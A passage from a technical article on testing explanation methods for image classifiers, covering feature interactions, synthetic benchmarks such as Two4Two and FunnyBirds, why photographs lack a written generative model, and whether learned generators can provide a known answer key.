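The answer key is therefore almost the same as the plain gradient, which explains the gradient's score of 0.980. A different intervention could have given a different method the highest score. For example, the label rule uses the sum $0.5\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1) + 0.25\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2) + 0.125\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$. At $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 reduces the sum by 0.0013, while lowering $x_2$ by 0.01 reduces it by 0.0028, so $x_2$ is more important. Setting $x_1$ to zero reduces the sum by 0.49, while setting $x_2$ to zero reduces it by 0.18, so $x_1$ is more important. Both results describe the function correctly, the first for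 small changes and the second for removing a feature.

### When either of two parts is enough

Removing one part at a time also gives misleading importance scores when parts can replace each other, as in the earlier classifier that needs either a beak or a wing. Let $a$ be 1 if part A is present and 0 if it is absent, and define $b$ the same way for part B. A network that responds to "A or B" computes $f = a + b - ab$. When both parts are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both get an importance of zero, even though the output depends only on these two parts.

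A network that responds to "A and B" computes $f = ab$. Removing either part now lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets the full score of 1. The table compares these scores with those from three explanation methods for an input with both parts, using an empty input as the baseline.

| Importance of (A, B) | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one part | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
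| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

For the first network, the Shapley value is the more helpful answer because it at least shows which two parts matter, even though it is wrong by the removal standard. But it is the same for both networks, so it doesn't show whether the network needs both parts or only one. The zeros are more useful to someone who wants to know what happens if a camera can't see the bird's wings.

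Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness test assumes the network processes each part separately, which the real network may not do. They argue that most explanations also give each feature its own score, so testing for combinations isn't yet sensible. The assumption fits BagNet better than most networks because BagNet adds up separate patches, and this may have contributed to its high score. Their completeness tests depend less on the assumption because they remove or keep several parts at once and accept any set of parts that is enough to identify the class.

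The remedy for correctness is to remove parts in combination as well. For two parts, the tester needs four versions of the image and can calculate

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{A only}) - f(\text{B only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

This is −1 for "A or B", +1 for "A and B", and 0 if the parts contribute independently. Five parts have 32 combinations, so the full set for 500 test birds is 16,000 images, which a renderer can produce easily. The tester could use the network's outputs on these images to calculate exact Shapley values for the parts and the effect of removing each one alone, then score every method against the quantity it is meant to estimate.

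## Why can nobody write down a generative model of photographs?

To write down a generative model of photographs, someone would have to specify which scenes occur and how often, $p(z)$; how each scene turns into pixels, $p(x \mid z)$; and what makes people call the result a dog or a teapot, $p(y \mid z)$.

*TWO4TWO* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) falls between flat tetrominoes and the artificial birds of FunnyBirds. Its library renders two abstract 3D animals, Peaky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. Four blocks in a row form the spine, and the other four form two pairs of arms. Stretchy has both pairs at the outer ends of the spine, while Peaky has one pair further in. A few more parameters set the colours of the animal and background, the roundness of the blocks, the bend in the spine, and the animal's rotation and position.

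| Images | Which scenes occur, $p(z)$ | How a scene becomes pixels, $p(x \mid z)$ | How it gets its label, $p(y \mid z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrominoes on noise | Known: shape, place, rotation, noise | Known: one formula | Known: which shape appears, or whether two shapes have the same sign |
| Rendered 3D shapes (Two4Two) | Known: about ten parameters with chosen distributions | Known: a renderer | Known: arm position, plus any bias the tester adds |
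| Rendered birds (FunnyBirds) | Known: part variants, viewpoint, background objects | Known: a renderer | Known: a list of part combinations |
| Photographs | Unknown | Physics largely known, its inputs unknown | Unknown |

The mapping to pixels is an obstacle for photographs mainly because nobody has a list of the factors it would take as input. Physicists know how light travels, but to compute an image they need a full description of the scene.

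### The size of the problem

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ numbers. If each number can take 256 values, there are about $10^{362{,}508}$ possible images, and nearly all of them look like static. A generative model has to assign nearly all its probability to the tiny fraction that could be photographs.

There are too few photographs to build a model by counting how often each combination of pixel values occurs. Two pixels alone have $256^6$, or about 280 trillion, possible colour combinations, and ImageNet has about 1.4 million images. Anyone who writes a model therefore has to assume a simple form for it. Even a model that records only how each pair of colour values varies together needs 11.3 billion variances and covariances. Assuming that images have the same statistics everywhere in the frame brings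 this below a million, but that assumption is false because skies tend to be at the top.

### Models of the pixels alone

The oldest approach describes the statistics of the pixels without modeling the scene. A Fourier transform splits an image into striped waves, from broad bands of light and dark to stripes one pixel wide, and gives the strength of each. Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) recount in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* that in photographs, a wave's strength is roughly proportional to one over its frequency, so the power, which is the strength squared, follows $P(f) \propto 1/f^2$.

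All the waves with frequencies between $f$ and $2f$ together have a power proportional to

$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{1}{u^2}\,2\pi u\,du = 2\pi \ln 2,$$

which doesn't depend on $f$. Each doubling of the frequency contains the same power, so zooming in or out leaves the spectrum unchanged. This suits photographs, where the same tree can be near or far away.

This model generates an image by shifting waves of the right strengths by random amounts and adding them up. The pixels then have a joint normal distribution, so the tester can calculate the distribution of any missing pixels from the others, as with the blood marker. But the images look like clouds. A sharp edge requires waves of many frequencies to change from dark to light at the same place, and random shifts almost never line them up.

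A wavelet, a small filter that responds to changes in brightness at one scale, can measure the difference. Its output on photographs is close to zero in most places and very large in a few, following a Laplace distribution or one with heavier tails. An output more than five standard deviations from the average has a probability of about 1 in 1,200 under a Laplace distribution, but only about 1 in 1.7 million under a normal one. The smoothed backgrounds in XAI-TRIS are normally distributed, so they have almost no edges of their own.

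The dead leaves model adds edges by letting objects hide one another. *Ideal Observer for Segmentation of Dead Leaves Images* (2025) sets it out in three steps:

1. Draw random flat shapes, the leaves $L_1, L_2, \ldots$, at random positions, in order from front to back.
2. Keep only the part of each leaf that no nearer leaf covers, $V_i = L_i \setminus \bigcup_{j<i} L_j$, and stop when the leaves fill the image.
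3. Give each leaf a colour and, if wanted, a texture.

*VibrantLeaves* (2025) notes that the dead leaves model is scale invariant if the number of leaves of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^{-3}$. A leaf's area grows as $r^2$, so before any overlap, leaves with radii from 10 to 20 pixels have the same total area as those from 20 to 40. With sizes like these, dead leaves images reproduce both the power-law spectrum and the heavy tails of photographs. *The dead leaves model* links the tails to occlusion, while *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010), which solves the model mathematically, attributes them to the scale invariance of objects.

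A matching spectrum is weaker evidence for a model than it seems, because a model could have the right form of spectrum and still be wrong about whether objects hide what is behind them. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) makes the leaves partly transparent, like tissue in an X-ray. If leaf sizes follow a power law, transparency multiplies the statistics of pixels taken two or four at a time by a constant, without changing their form.

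Dead leaves images also contain no recognizable objects. A leaf has no parts, and its position is independent of the other leaves, whereas a wheel in a photograph usually appears with a car. Even the colours may come from real images. *VibrantLeaves* recommends taking the colours for each generated image from a single photograph, because a global colour model makes the images too similar. This keeps together colours that occur together, but the colours then come from a distribution that nobody has written down.

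Some calculations are impractical even when the model is fully written down. Generating a dead leaves image is easy, but working back from the pixels to the leaves requires considering every way of dividing the pixels among leaves. There are 21,147 ways for 9 pixels and about $4.7 \times 10^{115}$ for a 10-by-10 image, and the exact calculation in *Ideal Observer for Segmentation of Dead Leaves Images* is practical only for up to 9 or 10 pixels. This is a problem for conditional Shapley values, which require the distribution of the missing pixels given the visible ones, but not for a tester who needs only a record of what was planted.

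Texture models use many more statistics. The best known, which Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli published in 2000, describes a sample texture by about 700 numbers, including measures of how wavelet outputs at neighbouring positions, orientations and scales vary together. An algorithm then adjusts random noise until it has the same numbers. This works well for gravel or woven cloth. Given a photograph of a street, the algorithm produces a jumble of brick-like and window-like scraps, because the numbers are averages over the whole image and don't record where anything is. They also describe only one sample, whereas a generative model of photographs would need the distribution of those numbers across all photographs.

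Baradad and colleagues tested how useful such images are for training vision networks. They trained a network without labels on images from one process, froze it, and then trained a linear classifier on its outputs to sort real photographs into 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 38.3% after training on dead leaves of various shapes, and 56.0% after training on images with realistic spectra, colours and wavelet statistics. A mixture of four processes reached 60.7%. A network with random weights got 10.8%, and one trained on ImageNet photographs got 86.1%. The written models clearly share a lot with photographs, but these scores don't measure how close each model is to the true distribution. Dead leaves scored lower than the images with realistic statistics, even though only dead leaves include objects that hide one another.

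### Which scenes occur

A model with objects needs rules for combining them. In *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (2007), Song-Chun Zhu and David Mumford treated a scene like a sentence, dividing it into objects and the objects into parts, with a probability for each alternative at each step. In *Meta-Sim* (2019), Kar, Prakash and colleagues describe a traffic grammar that lays out the centre line of a road, adds parallel lanes and places cars along them. Suppose a road has two lanes with probability 0.6, the left lane contains a vehicle with probability 0.5, and the vehicle is a van with probability 0.1. If the choices are independent, the probability of all three is 0.03.

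Grammars get closer to photographs than dead leaves models do, because they place cars on roads and wheels on cars. But somebody has to supply every probability, and Kar and colleagues point out that hand-set values are not guaranteed to match the real world. Their example is Virtual KITTI, which engineers and artists built to match driving videos from Karlsruhe. A version for Tokyo would need heavier traffic and more high-rises.

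Their own system learns some of the values instead. It adjusts attributes such as the position and orientation of objects until the rendered images resemble real ones, as measured by the features that a trained network extracts from both. The two sets of images can match in these features and still differ in ways that the features don't capture. *Meta-Sim* also assumes that the grammar already gives scenes the right structure. *Meta-Sim2* (2020) drops this assumption by also learning which rules to apply, although people still have to write the rules.

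*Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation* (Raistrick, Lipson and colleagues, 2023) introduced Infinigen, one of the most ambitious written models of natural scenes. Its 182 generators produce terrain, weather, plants and animals from random mathematical rules, without using photographs or scanned objects. They have about 1,070 named parameters, such as the height of a mountain, and many more unnamed ones. The researchers tuned the distributions to mirror nature. For the animals, they modelled 30 example heads and bodies and made sure that the generator could produce them. This shows that such animals can occur in Infinigen, but it doesn't show that they occur as often as in nature.

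The relations between parameters are even harder to get right. There are 571,915 pairs among 1,070 parameters, and treating any pair as independent is an assumption about the world. Snow tends to occur with some trees and not others, and low sunlight with long shadows and warm colours. The renderer computes the shadows from the position of the sun, but the physics of light doesn't determine which trees occur with snow.

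Newer systems can produce a wider range of scenes, but how often those scenes occur in reality remains uncertain. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Partially Observed Indoor Objects* (2026) describes Infinigen Indoors, which arranges furniture according to written constraints. *Sceniris* (2025) notes that procedural generators in general need a schema or configuration for the layout of a scene. A constraint can keep a chair from floating, but it doesn't show how often real chairs have a coat over the back.

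*InfiniDream* (Huang, Chien and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to edit Infinigen's code so that it can produce types of object its programmers never included. The new objects still vary with the random seed, but the range of variation now comes from the model's edits. The evaluation measures how well the images fit a text prompt, how much people like them, and how closely they resemble reference pictures generated from the same prompt, but it doesn't compare the range of variation with that found in nature.

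In *LychSim*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that procedural scenes miss the "long-tail diversity and organic randomness" of real ones. They start from environments that artists built for Unreal Engine 5, a game engine, and use written rules to add and rearrange objects. These scenes have more convincing lighting and layouts, but how often things appear in them reflects what artists offer in an online marketplace.

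Even a complete census of the world's objects wouldn't give the distribution of photographs, because people choose what to photograph. Someone photographing a dog waits until it looks at the camera, steps back to fit it in the frame, takes five pictures and uploads one. The people who compile a dataset then select from the uploaded pictures. To write down $p(z)$ for photographs, one would have to model these choices as well as the objects.

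### How a scene becomes pixels

The physics is in much better shape. In its basic form, the equation behind realistic rendering states that the light leaving a point on a surface is the light that the surface emits plus the light that it reflects:

$$L_o(\omega_o) = L_e(\omega_o) + \int f(\omega_i, \omega_o)\,L_i(\omega_i)\cos\theta_i\,d\omega_i.$$

Here $\omega_o$ is the direction towards the viewer, $L_i(\omega_i)$ is the light arriving from direction $\omega_i$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between $\omega_i$ and the perpendicular to the surface. The function $f$ describes how strongly the material reflects light from $\omega_i$ into $\omega_o$. The arriving light may come from other surfaces, where the same equation applies, so a renderer follows random paths of light around the scene and averages the results.

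Infinigen's renderer uses 10,000 random samples for each pixel of a 1920-by-1080 image. Generating a scene and rendering a pair of images takes 3.5 hours on the machine that Raistrick and colleagues tested. At that rate, one machine would need about 560 years to produce 1.4 million pairs, although many machines can share the work. Infinigen is slow partly because it models surface detail as real geometry, which video games often fake with a flat texture. A game engine is far faster. *PUG* (2023), which introduces a family of datasets called Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, reports about one second for a 512-by-512 image.

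The equation needs an $f$ for every material, and $f$ is hard to write for fur, wet leaves and skin. Skin lets light in at one point and out at another, which the basic equation doesn't cover. The model must also include the camera's lens blur, sensor noise, automatic colour correction and compression. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (2026) finds that procedural images give control and a reliable answer key but may miss real appearance and sensor statistics.

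A more realistic renderer also makes it harder to define which pixels a heatmap should highlight. Adding a tetromino to an image changes only the pixels on or next to the shape, but removing a dog from a rendered room also removes its shadow, its reflection in the window and the brownish light it casts on the carpet. Changing the lighting alters nearly every pixel. The tester can still find the dog's exact effect by rendering the scene with and without it, but the affected pixels no longer form a neat mask around an object.

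### The gap between renders and photographs

One of the PUG datasets contains 88,328 renders of 724 3D models, which belong to 151 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 classifier that labels 81.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly did best on the renders that vary the camera's horizontal angle, where it scored 38.1%. It scored 13.6% on those that vary the lighting. Swin, a transformer that did better than most, scored 83.6% on photographs and between 19.1% and 56.9% on renders.

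These drops reflect more than rendering quality. The dataset is designed to test robustness, so it includes tilted objects, odd textures and unusual lighting, which would make real photographs harder to classify too. It also covers only some of the ImageNet classes. The drops therefore combine what Kar and colleagues call the appearance gap (differences in how things look) and the content gap (differences in which objects occur and how they are arranged).

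An experiment by Raistrick and colleagues gives a better idea of how much content matters. They trained a network on 30,000 pairs of Infinigen images to match points between two views of a scene, which lets it estimate depth, and tested it on real photographs. In a photograph of a plant, the match was off by more than three pixels for 35.2% of pixels, a lower share than with any of the seven other training sets. In a photograph of shelves, the share was 55.1%, compared with 33.4% for a network trained on real indoor images. Infinigen's natural scenes contain few flat or plain surfaces, so the network had little practice with them.

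Across all ten test scenes, the average error was 29.7% after training on Infinigen, 32.5% after training on the real indoor images, and 25.0% after training on the best synthetic set. Real training images had no overall advantage for this task, and what the images show could matter more than whether a camera took them. The result may not carry over to classifiers, because matching points between two views depends less on what the objects are than recognizing them does.

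Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, tried to keep the content the same by rebuilding recorded drives through two South Korean districts in a digital twin, a simulator that models the actual roads, buildings and terrain. They replaced each recorded car, bus or truck with a similar one from a library and aligned the simulated sensors with the real ones. The renders still looked different from real images, so they trained a diffusion model, a type of learned generator, to turn them into realistic photographs.

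One vehicle detector trained on the resulting images reached 93.18% of the precision score of a detector trained on real images from those districts. It was trained on no real images from there, although the diffusion model was. Several of the researchers also worked for the simulator's maker at the time, which is a reason for independent replication. The diffusion step brings back the original problem for testing explanations, because part of the mapping from scene to pixels is again a network that nobody can interpret.

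### Who decides what a dog is?

Even if somebody solved all of this and could render scenes indistinguishable from photographs, in the right proportions, the renderer would not provide the label rule.

In Two4Two, the rule is explicit. Arm position separates the two classes except in a small range where they overlap, and Schuessler and colleagues include the overlap so that a network benefits from using a second cue. For example, suppose that a certain arm position is equally common in both classes, and that 80% of Peakies but only 20% of Stretchies are blue, regardless of their arms. If the classes are equally frequent, the probability that a blue animal with this arm position is a Peaky is

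$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

The tester therefore knows that colour is tied to the label, when it helps, and by how much.

No such rule exists for "dog". People can look at a picture of a puppy, a dog seen from behind or a tail at the edge of the frame and label it "dog", but they cannot state how they do it. A complete written rule would itself be a dog classifier, and there would be little reason to train a network. The label also depends on the image in a way the three-part process leaves out. If the dog is a dark smudge behind a sofa, the scene contains a dog, but someone who sees only the photograph may not label it "dog".

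A simulator can avoid this problem by using the name of the 3D model as the label, but that gives a rule only for whole objects. Each dog model comes with ears, a snout and a tail, so the rule doesn't determine whether the ears should count for more than the tail. FunnyBirds defines its classes by their parts, so it can give a more detailed answer.

In photographs, the label "dog" correlates with many things besides the animal, such as leads, lawns, sofas and people's hands, and often a typical distance and height. All of these belong to the data ground truth, but most people would probably object to a classifier that recognized dogs by their leads. Readers of explanations also differ in what they expect. Schuessler and colleagues cite a study in which some participants began to reason about specific horse-riding equipment, which suggested they knew more about the subject than others did.

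A perfect renderer would at least let the tester find the model ground truth, by removing the lead as cleanly as a wing can be removed in FunnyBirds. But it could not determine whether the lead should count, because that depends on what people want the classifier to do.

### What the simplifications remove

*PUG* describes a trade-off between photorealism and control in tests of image classifiers. This trade-off is especially awkward in tests of explanations, because the simplifications that make the truth known also remove many of the conditions in which explanation methods fail.

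Another PUG dataset shows how this happens. It combines 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles in every possible way, for a total of 215,040 images. If a network recognizes an elephant on a road but not in a museum, the background must be the cause, since nothing else has changed. But including every combination also makes the animal independent of the background. A network trained on the whole dataset can't improve its guesses by using the background, whereas one trained on photographs can learn that camels tend to stand on sand. Testing an explanation method on the first network therefore doesn't require it to distinguish the camel's influence from the sand's.

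Similarly, the independent features and plain backgrounds of simpler benchmarks make the answer key more trustworthy but a good score less informative about photographs.

Testers can restore some of the difficulty by correlating the noise, as in XAI-TRIS, or by tying a second cue to the class. In Two4Two, a few lines of code can make the animal's rotation depend on its class. Schuessler and colleagues added biases in colour and rotation to their images, trained a network, and asked 30 people to study a grid of the images sorted by the network's scores. While 83% of participants recognized that the network used the arm position, only 43% noticed that it used colour and 47% rotation.

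About half of the participants therefore missed a correlation in images with only about ten parameters. Photographs have far more parameters, including many that nobody has noticed, and a tester can only include the known ones in a generative model.

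## Can a learned image generator stand in for the known model?

Since nobody can write down a generative model of photographs, the obvious alternative is to learn one. A learned generator is a model, usually a neural network, that someone has trained on real images to produce new ones. Whether it can replace a known generative model depends on which of three things the tester needs from it:

- **Realistic samples** let the tester train and test networks on images that resemble photographs.
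- **A computable probability for each image** lets the tester work out the best possible classifier.
- **Hidden factors with a known meaning** let the tester say that the label depends on the beak, for example, and check whether an explanation agrees.

### What four kinds of generator provide

A normalizing flow turns a list of random numbers into an image through a series of reversible steps, so running it backwards gives the numbers behind any image. A mixture of factor analysers describes images as a collection of normal distributions, each covering a cluster of similar pictures. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to generate images and a second to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and makes a new image by starting with pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

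| Generator | Realistic samples | Probability of a given image | Hidden factors with known meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | Fair, on small images | Exact | No |
| Mixture of factor analysers | Recognizable but blurred | Exact | No |
| GAN | Sharp | Impractical to compute | No |
| Diffusion model | Often photorealistic | Approximate and slow | Only what the prompt specifies |

GANs typically turn a few hundred random numbers into many thousands of pixel values. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) note in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* that the resulting images probably occupy fewer dimensions than real ones do, like a sheet of paper in a room. The problem is that nearly every possible image lies off the sheet, where the model assigns it zero probability.

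One can estimate an image's probability under a diffusion model by turning the denoising into a reversible process and solving a differential equation. But many text-to-image systems work on a compressed version of the image, so this method estimates the probability of the compressed code, not of the pixels.

### The lowest possible error, computed exactly

Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, used flows to compute the Bayes error, which is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution. Their flow draws hidden numbers $z$ for class $j$ from a normal distribution $q_j$ with mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then turns them into an image $x = T(z)$. The density of that image within the class is

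$$p_j(x) = \frac{q_j(z)}{|\det J_T(z)|},$$

where $J_T$ is the matrix of derivatives of $T$, and its determinant measures how much $T$ stretches the space around $z$. If $T$ doubles all distances along a line, for instance, it spreads the same probability over twice the length and halves the density. All classes share the same $T$, so the stretching cancels when one compares them:

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} = \frac{q_1(z)}{q_2(z)}.$$

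The best possible classifier needs only this ratio and how common each class is. It therefore makes the same decision about an image as about the hidden numbers behind it, with the same error. So one can compute the error for the normal distributions and ignore the network that generates the images.

For two equally common classes,

$$\text{Bayes error} = 1 - \Phi\left(\tfrac12\,\bigl\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mu_1-\mu_2)\bigr\|\right),$$

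where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the class means are 2 standard deviations apart, the error is $1-\Phi(1) \approx 15.9\%$. The tester can also make the task easier or harder by multiplying every standard deviation by a "temperature". A temperature of 0.5 puts the same means 4 standard deviations apart and lowers the error to 2.3%, while a temperature of 2 raises it to 30.9%. With more than two classes there is no such formula, but a numerical integration method gives accurate results.

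Theisen and colleagues trained flows on standard sets of small images, such as handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained classifiers on images from the flows and compared their errors with the Bayes error. On synthetic clothing images, a strong network's error was close to the Bayes error at temperatures below 0.5 but clearly higher at temperatures above 1. This comparison is useful before testing an explanation because it shows how much of a network's error comes from the task and how much from the network.

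The calculation is exact only for the flow's own images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the flow's Bayes error was 2.46%, but the best published classifier had an error of 0.3% on the real photographs, which would be practically impossible if the flow matched the real distribution. The best published error was below the flow's Bayes error for six of the eleven datasets, though usually by much less. Theisen and colleagues say that the flows may have had too few training images for CIFAR-10, and that they see no obvious way to check how close the flow's error is to the true one. They used only images of 32 by 32 pixels, because the calculation needs too much memory for much larger ones.

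### Faces with a computable best classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, used mixtures of factor analysers instead. Each component $i$ of a mixture generates images as

$$x = \mu_i + A_i z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_i$ is an average image, the columns of $A_i$ are a few directions in which images in that cluster vary, $z$ holds random amounts of each, and $\varepsilon$ is pixel noise. A few directions can go a long way. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), who fitted such mixtures to handwritten digits in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates that 784-pixel images of digits vary in only about 14 dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each, in about 35.

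Richardson and Weiss fitted one mixture to the smiling faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and another to the rest. They then sampled new training and test images from the two mixtures. The optimal classifier calculates an image's probability under each mixture and picks the higher. They made 12 datasets of faces this way, with labels such as eyeglasses and high cheekbones, and 3 of digits. The sampled faces are varied and recognizable but somewhat blurred.

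Another advantage of a mixture of normal distributions for testing explanations is that when some pixels are missing, the rest still follow such a mixture. A tester could cover the mouth and calculate exactly how likely the face is to be smiling given the other pixels. The tester could also calculate the distribution of the covered pixels given the others, which conditional Shapley values require. A flow readily gives probabilities only for complete images.

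### Why the exact calculations don't show which pixels matter

For two classes in the flow by Theisen and colleagues, the optimal classifier's score is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers, $a \cdot z + b$. The score is simple in terms of the hidden numbers but may not be in terms of pixels, because each hidden number comes from running the image backwards through a deep network and may depend on every pixel. To find out which pixels matter, the tester would need to apply an explanation method to that network, but the test is meant to check such methods.

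The mixtures have a formula that can be used directly, but the optimal classifier computed from it may rely on evidence that has little to do with the label's ordinary meaning. Suppose the fitted pixel noise is 2% stronger for one class than for the other. Nobody could see the difference, but someone who could isolate the noise and average its square over 10,000 pixel values would identify the class correctly about 92% of the time. Richardson and Weiss made a version of their datasets with the same noise in every component, which removes this clue, but other small differences between the two fits can add up in the same way. The optimal classifier was close to 100% accurate on every dataset, including the one for high cheekbones, though people would surely disagree about that label more often than the classifier was wrong. This suggests that some of its evidence comes from how the mixtures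 fit the data rather than from the cheekbones.

A network trained on these images may also use different evidence from the optimal classifier. Richardson and Weiss measured how much an image must change to flip a classifier's decision, using the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For smiling, the average was 3.14 for the optimal classifier, enough to change the face visibly. For a convolutional network it was 0.86, and the altered face looked almost identical to the original. The networks were highly accurate, but they showed the same weakness in all 15 datasets, and training on up to a million images didn't fix it. An answer key based on the optimal classifier would therefore be wrong for these networks.

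### Many sets of factors fit the same images

The images don't determine what a generator's hidden numbers are. This is called the identifiability problem, and it is an obstacle to making the generator readable by finding out what each number controls.

Suppose that two independent factors, size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, generate the images, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

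$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A generator that starts from them, converts them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$, and draws the image produces the same images with the same probabilities. But raising $u_1$ makes the object both larger and brighter.

If the label depends only on size, the answer key for the first generator contains only $z_1$. The key for the second contains both $u_1$ and $u_2$ equally, since $z_1 = (u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$. More images can't show which key is right, because both generators produce the same images.

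The same mixing works for factors that aren't normally distributed, as long as they are independent and continuous. One can reshape them into normal ones, mix them as above, and reshape them back. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such alternatives exist in which every new factor depends on every old one. They also trained more than 12,000 models on images with known factors. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the factors.

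In a flow, we can replace the hidden numbers $z$ with $Mz$, for any invertible matrix $M$, and have the network undo the change before it generates the image. The Bayes error stays the same because invertible transformations preserve it, which is also what makes it computable. In a mixture of factor analysers, we can rotate the directions in $A_i$ without changing the distribution of the images.

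Later work looked for extra assumptions that would rule out the alternatives. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that a second observed variable, such as the time or a class label, can help if the factors are independent given its value and their distributions change enough with it. For example, suppose that in a second class of images, size has a variance of 4 and brightness still has a variance of 1. Within that class, the mixed factors $u_1$ and $u_2$ have a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so they are no longer independent and the assumption rules them out. But the theorem applies only if the second variable has more distinct values than there are factors, and the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are too few for a flow with 3,072 hidden numbers.

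In 2020, Locatello and other colleagues showed that pairs of images can also be enough, under certain conditions, if the images in each pair differ in only some factors and we know how many changed, even without knowing which. Consecutive video frames may come close to this, but unrelated photographs don't. In 2023, Jack Brady and colleagues instead restricted the mapping from factors to pixels, and proved that the objects in a scene can be separated if, among other conditions, each pixel depends on only one object. Shadows and reflections violate that condition.

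Even when such assumptions hold, the factors are unlabeled. Someone has to vary each one, look at the resulting images and decide what it controls, such as the angle of the head.

### Treating the prompt as the known cause

Text-to-image models seem to avoid this problem, because the tester names the cause in words. A prompt for a dog on a beach produces a picture that, with luck, shows a dog on a beach. In terms of the generative model, however, the prompt $c$ fixes only a small part of the scene, and the generator fills in the rest, $r$:

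$$p(x \mid c) = \int p(x \mid c, r)\,p(r \mid c)\,dr.$$

The generator learned $p(r \mid c)$ from captioned images, and this distribution determines what else appears in the picture. If dogs in those images often wore collars, the generated dogs probably will too, and the tester will have added collars without meaning to. The prompt also doesn't specify which pixels show the dog, so the tester has no mask for scoring a heatmap.

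Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, apply the idea to a kind of explanation that doesn't need a mask, a short text describing what a neuron in a vision network responds to. Their test has three steps:

1. Give the description to a text-to-image model as a prompt and generate a set of images.
2. Record the neuron's activation on these images and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
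3. Compare the two sets of activations.

The first score, the AUC, is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image does. The second is the difference between the average activations for generated and control images, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

To check the test, Kopf and colleagues used neurons in the output layer, each of which corresponds to a known ImageNet class. For 50 of these neurons in each of four networks, they compared the correct class name with a randomly chosen one. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and the random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49, which is about chance level. Generated images activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped substantially.

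This check is fairly easy to pass because the wrong descriptions are usually very wrong, and a description that is nearly right is harder to catch. Suppose a neuron responds only to water, and an explanation method describes it as a boat detector. If 95% of the generated boat pictures contain water, compared with 10% of the control photographs, the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image in $0.95 \times 0.9 \approx 86\%$ of pairs. The wrong description gets a high AUC because the generator added water that the description didn't mention. To expose the mistake, the tester would need pictures of boats on dry land and of water without boats.

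Generators don't always follow such requests. *GenEval*, a 2023 benchmark by Dhruba Ghosh, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Ludwig Schmidt, uses an object detector to check whether images match their prompts. Stable Diffusion XL, the generator that Kopf and colleagues mainly used, drew both of two requested objects 74% of the time. It gave each of two objects its requested colour 23% of the time, and placed one object correctly relative to another 15% of the time. Newer generators do considerably better, but a tester still has to check each picture, usually with another neural network.

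Content the prompt didn't ask for can be just as common. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues reported in 2023 that DALL-E 2, an earlier image generator, produced images of white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director". A classifier trained on such images could learn to recognize white men, and an explanation that correctly showed this would fail a test that treated the prompt as the cause.

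### Generated pictures of a concept

Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed comparison in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*. They studied explanations that measure how much a concept such as "striped" contributes to a class such as "zebra". The version they mainly used averages a network's internal activations on images of the concept and subtracts the average for unrelated images. It then uses the resulting concept vector to calculate an importance score.

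Astolfi and colleagues made these vectors for 41 concepts in four classification networks, once from real images and once from the images of each of three generators. The average cosine similarity between real and generated vectors was 0.54 for Flux 1.1 and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0.54 corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees. Some of this similarity may come from the calculation itself, which subtracts the same average from both vectors. The similarity also varied a lot between concepts. With GPT-Image-1, it was 0.70 for "guitarist" but only 0.25 for "plastic".

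The generated images were also less varied. Astolfi and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to measure the similarity between images of the same concept. The similarity averaged 0.74 for real images and between 0.86 and 0.91 for generated ones.

Replacing real concept images with generated ones changed the importance scores by about 0.04 on average, ignoring direction. For comparison, when GPT-Image-1 edited the concept out of the class images, scores based on real concept images fell by 0.031 on average. Switching to generated concept images therefore changed the scores about as much as removing the concept from the class images. Scores based on generated concept images fell by only 0.013 to 0.016 after the same edit.

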